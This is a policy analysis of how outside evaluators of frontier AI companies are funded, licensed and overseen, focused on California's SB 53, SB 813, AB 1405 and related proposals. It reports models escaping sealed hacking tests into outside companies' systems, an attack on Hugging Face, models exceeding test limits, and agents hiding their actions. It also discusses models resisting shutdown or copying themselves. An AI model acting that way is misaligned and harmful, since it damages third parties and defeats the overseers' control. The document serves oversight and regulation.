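Accenture appears to fail the first demand because it does other business with Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements meet the demand for several evaluators but not the demand for equal access, and OpenAI's power to redact limits the evaluators' editorial control. The last demand also helps with repeat access, because a company that drops a critical evaluator will find it harder to hide the problem if other evaluators can still see it.

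### Fees, donations and pooled funds

Direct fees are the quickest way to expand evaluation. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because of urgency, although it favours pooled or government money in the long term. Each company plans to invest $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year.

Evaluators funded by donations don't need payment from the companies they assess, and METR planned to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic. But Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the field's needs. Donors can also have their own interests. During its six days at OpenAI, METR used about $67,000 worth of computing a day. Many non-profits could not afford this, so even evaluators that refuse fees may depend on developers for free use of their models.

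Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, that an independent non-profit would manage. Because the Forum's members are AI companies, the public would need to see who appoints the non-profit's directors. The fund would also need a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

A pooled fund is the best of the three for routine assessments, because a company could not punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the soft pressure that Saurous described would remain if companies could still reject the assessors the fund chose. Members would have to agree in advance to accept them, or a public authority would have to assign them, as advisers to California's governor have suggested.

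### Oversight of the evaluators

Evaluators can also cause harm. Irregular was the contractor for tests in which models reached real companies. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from hacking tests meant to be sealed off and entered outside organisations' systems. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. It attributed the incidents to a combination of the test set-ups, their controls and the models' growing abilities.

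Hacking tests often run with a model's safeguards lowered, so the contractor's test environment may be the main barrier between the model and the internet. Even a developer with good security can cause an attack on outside systems by giving such a model to a contractor with a badly configured network.

Nobody routinely inspects private evaluators to check that their test networks are secure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, represents evaluators, and several of them have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard. The standard covers working conditions and conflicts of interest, but meeting it would not show that a test network is secure. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on safety and security audits, has no power to license or ban an evaluator.

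Some of the measures Hurel and colleagues designed against theft would also help here, such as a security check before access and a duty to report incidents. An evaluator that runs hacking tests should have to show, ideally to someone other than the developer that hired it, that its network can contain an agent that tries to escape. The contract should state who watches each test, who can stop it, and who warns the victim if a model escapes. METR is investigating the Anthropic incidents, but the field is so small that evaluators may often end up investigating their peers.

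## Licensed and compulsory audits: California and Illinois

Nobody licenses the private evaluators that now work inside AI companies, but California is preparing to. In September 2026 the state passed two laws about who may audit AI developers and how an auditor can gain state recognition. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

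California's rules come in layers, and only some of them bind developers.

| Measure | What is compulsory | Who is covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents | developers of the largest models, with extra duties for those with high revenue | January 2026 |
| SB 813 | the state must write criteria for recognising verifiers; developers have no duties | auditors that apply | criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
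| AB 1405 | registration and rules on independence | anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | earlier deadlines for SB 813 and AB 1405 | state agencies | 18 September 2026 |

### SB 53: disclosure by developers

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that no outsider tested the model.

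Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The state sees only the developer's own assessment. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly (2025). But the law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

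The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of its annual revenue. The EU can fine a company of that size €15 million.

### SB 813: recognition for verifiers

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, reproduces the statute). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses.

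A verifier may charge those companies reasonable market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. As under OpenAI's similar rule, the verifier can still hope for another contract.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence. Missing a serious danger is not itself on the list, so a verifier that carefully applied a weak test could keep its designation unless the agency treated the miss as a sign of incompetence.

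Each year, verifiers will report to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. The law does not require them to report what they found at any company. They can remove trade secrets and security details, provided they describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years.

SB 813 explicitly makes hiring a verifier voluntary for developers. A developer might still want to hire one because, if someone sues over harm caused by its model, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard. The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

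The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes the January 2026 version of the bill, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, and names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency, with no dedicated funding. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria.

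### AB 1405: a register of auditors

From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state. This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count. A test of how well a model can hack might not, because the definition is based on compliance rather than danger. Some of the evaluators who do the riskiest work might therefore not have to register.

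Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main duties. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for what the audit covers.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit is weaker. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor could finish a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the company days later. Even a three-month ban would remove the most obvious temptation to favour the company.

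AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle and lets members of the public report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration fees will help pay for this once the legislature approves the spending.

### What the executive order changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September and ordered faster work on them nine days later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. It also makes the deadline for setting up the register 13 months earlier, on 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because a governor cannot change that date by order.

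The order placed no duties on AI companies. It did ask the agency to advise by mid-November on four possible changes to the law:

- putting verifiers inside the laboratories of all large developers;
- having verifiers check the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test repeatedly;
- widening the definition of a critical incident to include a range of losses of control.

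### The November proposals

The agency published its 85-page response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who has long argued for licensed private regulators. The report's recommendations are not yet binding.

The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests. Companies would face independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would replace the weakest part of SB 53, under which each company writes the framework it must follow.

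| | Laws already passed | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | the developer, in its own framework | the state |
| Who tests? | the developer, and an auditor if it wants one | the developer and licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | the developer | the developer, with a surcharge on audit fees |
| Who sees the results? | mainly the developer, with summaries for the public and the state | the state, without redactions |
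| Who can act on them? | the developer; the attorney general can seek penalties | also the state, which could order an emergency shutdown |

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a supportive commentary, Wiblin explains that the proposals would shift the burden of proof by requiring a company to show that it complied with the standards. If it could not, a court could forbid further development of a model until it did. Verifiers would have access to the people and information they needed, which would go well beyond the agreements described in the previous section.

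The report is more cautious about who chooses the verifier. It recommends that the state consider having officials assign evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Until officials decide to do this, companies could keep choosing their own verifiers.

The surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than audits. Cheap audits would incur a smaller surcharge than thorough ones, which would slightly encourage developers to choose cheap audits. A levy on a developer's revenue or computing would raise money without this effect and could also pay the verifiers.

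#### Emergency shutdown

Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that California could order a shutdown when an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. Each company would need a shutdown plan that a verifier had checked. According to Wiblin, testers would look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers, or an outsider gaining access to the controls.

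This power would work best on models that run on a developer's own computers, since it would not extend to other people's copies of an open-weight model. Shutting down a popular model by mistake would disrupt the businesses that relied on it, so the state would need people who could judge the evidence within hours. Verifiers already working inside the company could supply that evidence much faster than a new investigation could.

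#### AI that builds AI

Developers would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin considers this the most important proposal, and warns that a company could evade it by relabelling research as something else. Checking the quarterly figures would take different skills from testing a model, because the verifier would need to read usage records and work out what thousands of AI agents had been doing.

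The report's proposals would also cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Any loss of control would be reportable, even if nobody was hurt.

### Where the bills stood in early December

Newsom said in late November that he wanted the legislation passed within 30 days. He thought the next administration would otherwise take five or six months longer, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). Nothing had passed by 2 December. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that all unfinished bills had lapsed on 30 November, and that the new legislature planned only a short organising session on 7 December before a recess until 4 January.

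Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order to let agencies prepare for laws that had not yet been enacted.

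His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January. He has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He did not mention the cap on AI research by AI.

When a new law would take effect depends on how it passes. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats hold more than that, but a few reluctant members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. CalMatters reported that a law passed in a special session would take effect immediately. According to Wiblin, a special session can pass a law by simple majority, but that law would take effect about three months after the session ends.

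Companies could also challenge a law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it restricts free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or lets the state shut down a model without due process. Congress could override it too, although the competing federal bills differ on how much state law they would preserve.

### Illinois and New York

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit each year, which guarantees auditors some business. California's laws don't require audits, and the state has so far created a credential that developers may ignore.

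California's work could still help Illinois. If the agency meets its May 2027 deadline, its criteria for a competent verifier will be public several months before the first Illinois audits. SB 813 also asks the agency to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable. Both states could then rely on the same audit, which means that errors in it could mislead both.

A yearly audit is better suited to checking things that usually change slowly, such as whether a company keeps proper records, protects its models from theft and listens to its safety staff. Models change faster, so an annual audit that covered only the latest one could miss an earlier one. The state would also need tests triggered by new models or new abilities.

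New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, so New York will get information sooner than California does at present. The act does not require an independent audit, so New York, like California, will mostly have to trust the developer's account.

### How each law decides whom to cover

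Under these laws, whether a developer faces scrutiny depends on its size. The federal proposals and the EU's rules are useful comparisons because they measure size differently.

| Rule | Training threshold | Money threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | 10²⁶ operations | none | capable models trained with less computing |
| SB 53, full duties | 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $500 million | well-funded companies with few sales |
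| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $500 million | the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | applies to frontier developers | revenue above $500 million | the same |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | none | small models that the Commission has not designated |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | very large models | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | capable models from smaller companies |
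| AI Kill Switch Act | more than $100 million of computing | more than $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | new and internal models |

Reaching the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. This estimate assumes that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, that training uses 40% of that, and that each chip-hour costs $2. Training would then take about 69 million chip-hours. This cost excludes nearly all universities and small companies, as the threshold is intended to do.

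A computing threshold works less well as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched two years later with 5 × 10²⁵. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the threshold. Developers can also increase a model's abilities with little additional computing by training a small model on a large one's answers or giving an old model better tools.

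Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with no revenue could raise $5 billion, train a powerful model and use it only internally. It would have only basic duties under SB 53 and would not have to undergo the Illinois audit. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose product became hugely popular in spring could also avoid the full duties until the following January.

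A company that can pay for $140 million of computing can probably afford an audit even if its revenue is low, so revenue is an imperfect measure of who can afford to comply. Anthropic's draft handles this better by counting research spending as an alternative to revenue (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in the details, because the draft would cover Anthropic itself and override some state laws on outside evaluation.

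The AI Kill Switch Act requires a system to meet both kinds of test. According to Broadband Breakfast, the system must have cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. This combination is unhelpful because a newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the shutdown power would not apply to it when people knew least about it.

A state could instead use the tiered testing described earlier to decide which companies to audit. Every company that uses more than a modest amount of computing would run a few standard tests. A high score, a serious incident or a plan to give the model wide access would trigger an audit, regardless of the company's revenue.

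### The case for competing verifiers

SB 813 is based on "regulatory markets", an idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would choose among the licensed regulators, who would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

Supporters mainly expect private verifiers to be able to pay enough to hire people who understand the technology, and to replace outdated tests without waiting for a new law. Speed matters because some of the hacking tests described earlier lost much of their value within about a year.

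Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would establish how much risk a model posed, and officials would decide how much society should accept.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that this separation would hold. He points out that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Licensing could even give politicians a new way to interfere, since the state could threaten to revoke the licence of a verifier whose findings it disliked. Written grounds for revocation and a right of appeal would reduce that risk. Several private verifiers would still be harder to silence than one government office, such as the American testing centre that stopped publishing its research.

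Scholl's main objection is that companies choosing their own verifier will tend to prefer one that is quick, cheap and satisfied with the minimum, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. A verifier that demanded more than the state required would lose business. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has also warned about minimal compliance.

Customers may not correct this. Strict fire safety rules help sell a building because the buyer wants it to survive a fire. But the buyer of an AI model may care more about its features than its safety, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people.

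Scholl also does not expect penalties to have much effect. FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Governments also hesitate to impose penalties that would destroy a large audit firm.

### Whether licence removal and state assignment would help

In a hypothetical example, a verifier earns $10 million in profit a year from each of its four clients, so its licence is worth $200 million over five years. A harsh report has a 30% chance of driving the client away, at an expected cost of $15 million. A lenient report avoids that cost but may lead to the loss of the licence.

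| What happens to a lenient verifier | Leniency pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| It loses its licence straight away | 7.5% |
| It loses its licence ten years later, and values future money 10% less each year | about 19% |
| The state removes its licence in only one proven case out of four | 30% |
| It pays a fine of $745,000 | 100% |

The threat of removing a licence can work, then, but only if the state acts quickly and is willing to carry it out. A small fine is useless, since a verifier gains more from leniency than the fine takes away, even when it is certain to be caught. The numbers also support Scholl's point that the threat of punishment may be too distant to matter if a bad audit comes to light only after a disaster.

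State assignment changes the verifier's incentives more directly. If the company cannot choose its verifier, a harsh report loses the verifier no business, so the $15 million is no longer at stake. The verifier could still save money by doing less work. If that saved $2 million, it would be profitable whenever the chance of being caught was below 1%. The state therefore also needs a way to check the quality of the verifier's work.

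One way for the state to detect dishonest verifiers before an accident happens is to give some audits to two verifiers who do not see each other's work. Suppose the state does this for a random 10% of audits, and the second verifier finds 70% of the faults that the first one hid. A dishonest verifier then has a 7% chance of being caught on each audit, and about a 52% chance over ten.

Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This is true if every verifier gets the same amount of work regardless of quality. The state could instead assign more audits to verifiers that find faults others miss, or whose methods other testers adopt. Verifiers would then compete to impress the state instead of the company. However, this would require officials to recognise good work, and private verifiers were supposed to make up for the government's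 lack of expertise.

State assignment and licence removal together answer most of Scholl's objection about incentives, but they do not fix a weak standard. A verifier that checks only what the rules require is doing its job, even if the rules are poor. The November proposal to give the state unredacted findings would help officials see where the rules fall short, particularly if verifiers had to report serious dangers that no standard covered.

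The supply of verifiers may be the biggest obstacle. Apollo Research sent six people to OpenAI to examine one set of questions. If ten developers each needed permanent teams of that size for four kinds of risk, the verifiers would need 240 specialists, which is a lot for such a small field. Until the field grows, the state could rely on penalties it would actually use, such as barring a verifier from one kind of audit, and remove verifiers only for dishonesty.

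### Carnegie's advice on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check what the companies claim. The report argues that the law's main value is to produce evidence for later laws. It also recommends that California build up its evaluators and make sure it is told about serious incidents.

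They warn that early choices, such as which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. The warning also applies to the new bills. If the state accepts vague frameworks in the first year, companies will treat them as the norm, and a verifier will have little to check companies against.

Sorting incident reports will become harder if legislators widen the definition of an incident. At the rate of unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute found in its agent tests, 1,000 similar runs would then produce about 80 incidents, each of which the developer would have to report within 48 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could miss a serious one. The office could ask for immediate reports when an agent reaches someone else's system or hides what it did, and for a regular count of attempts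 that the developer blocked.
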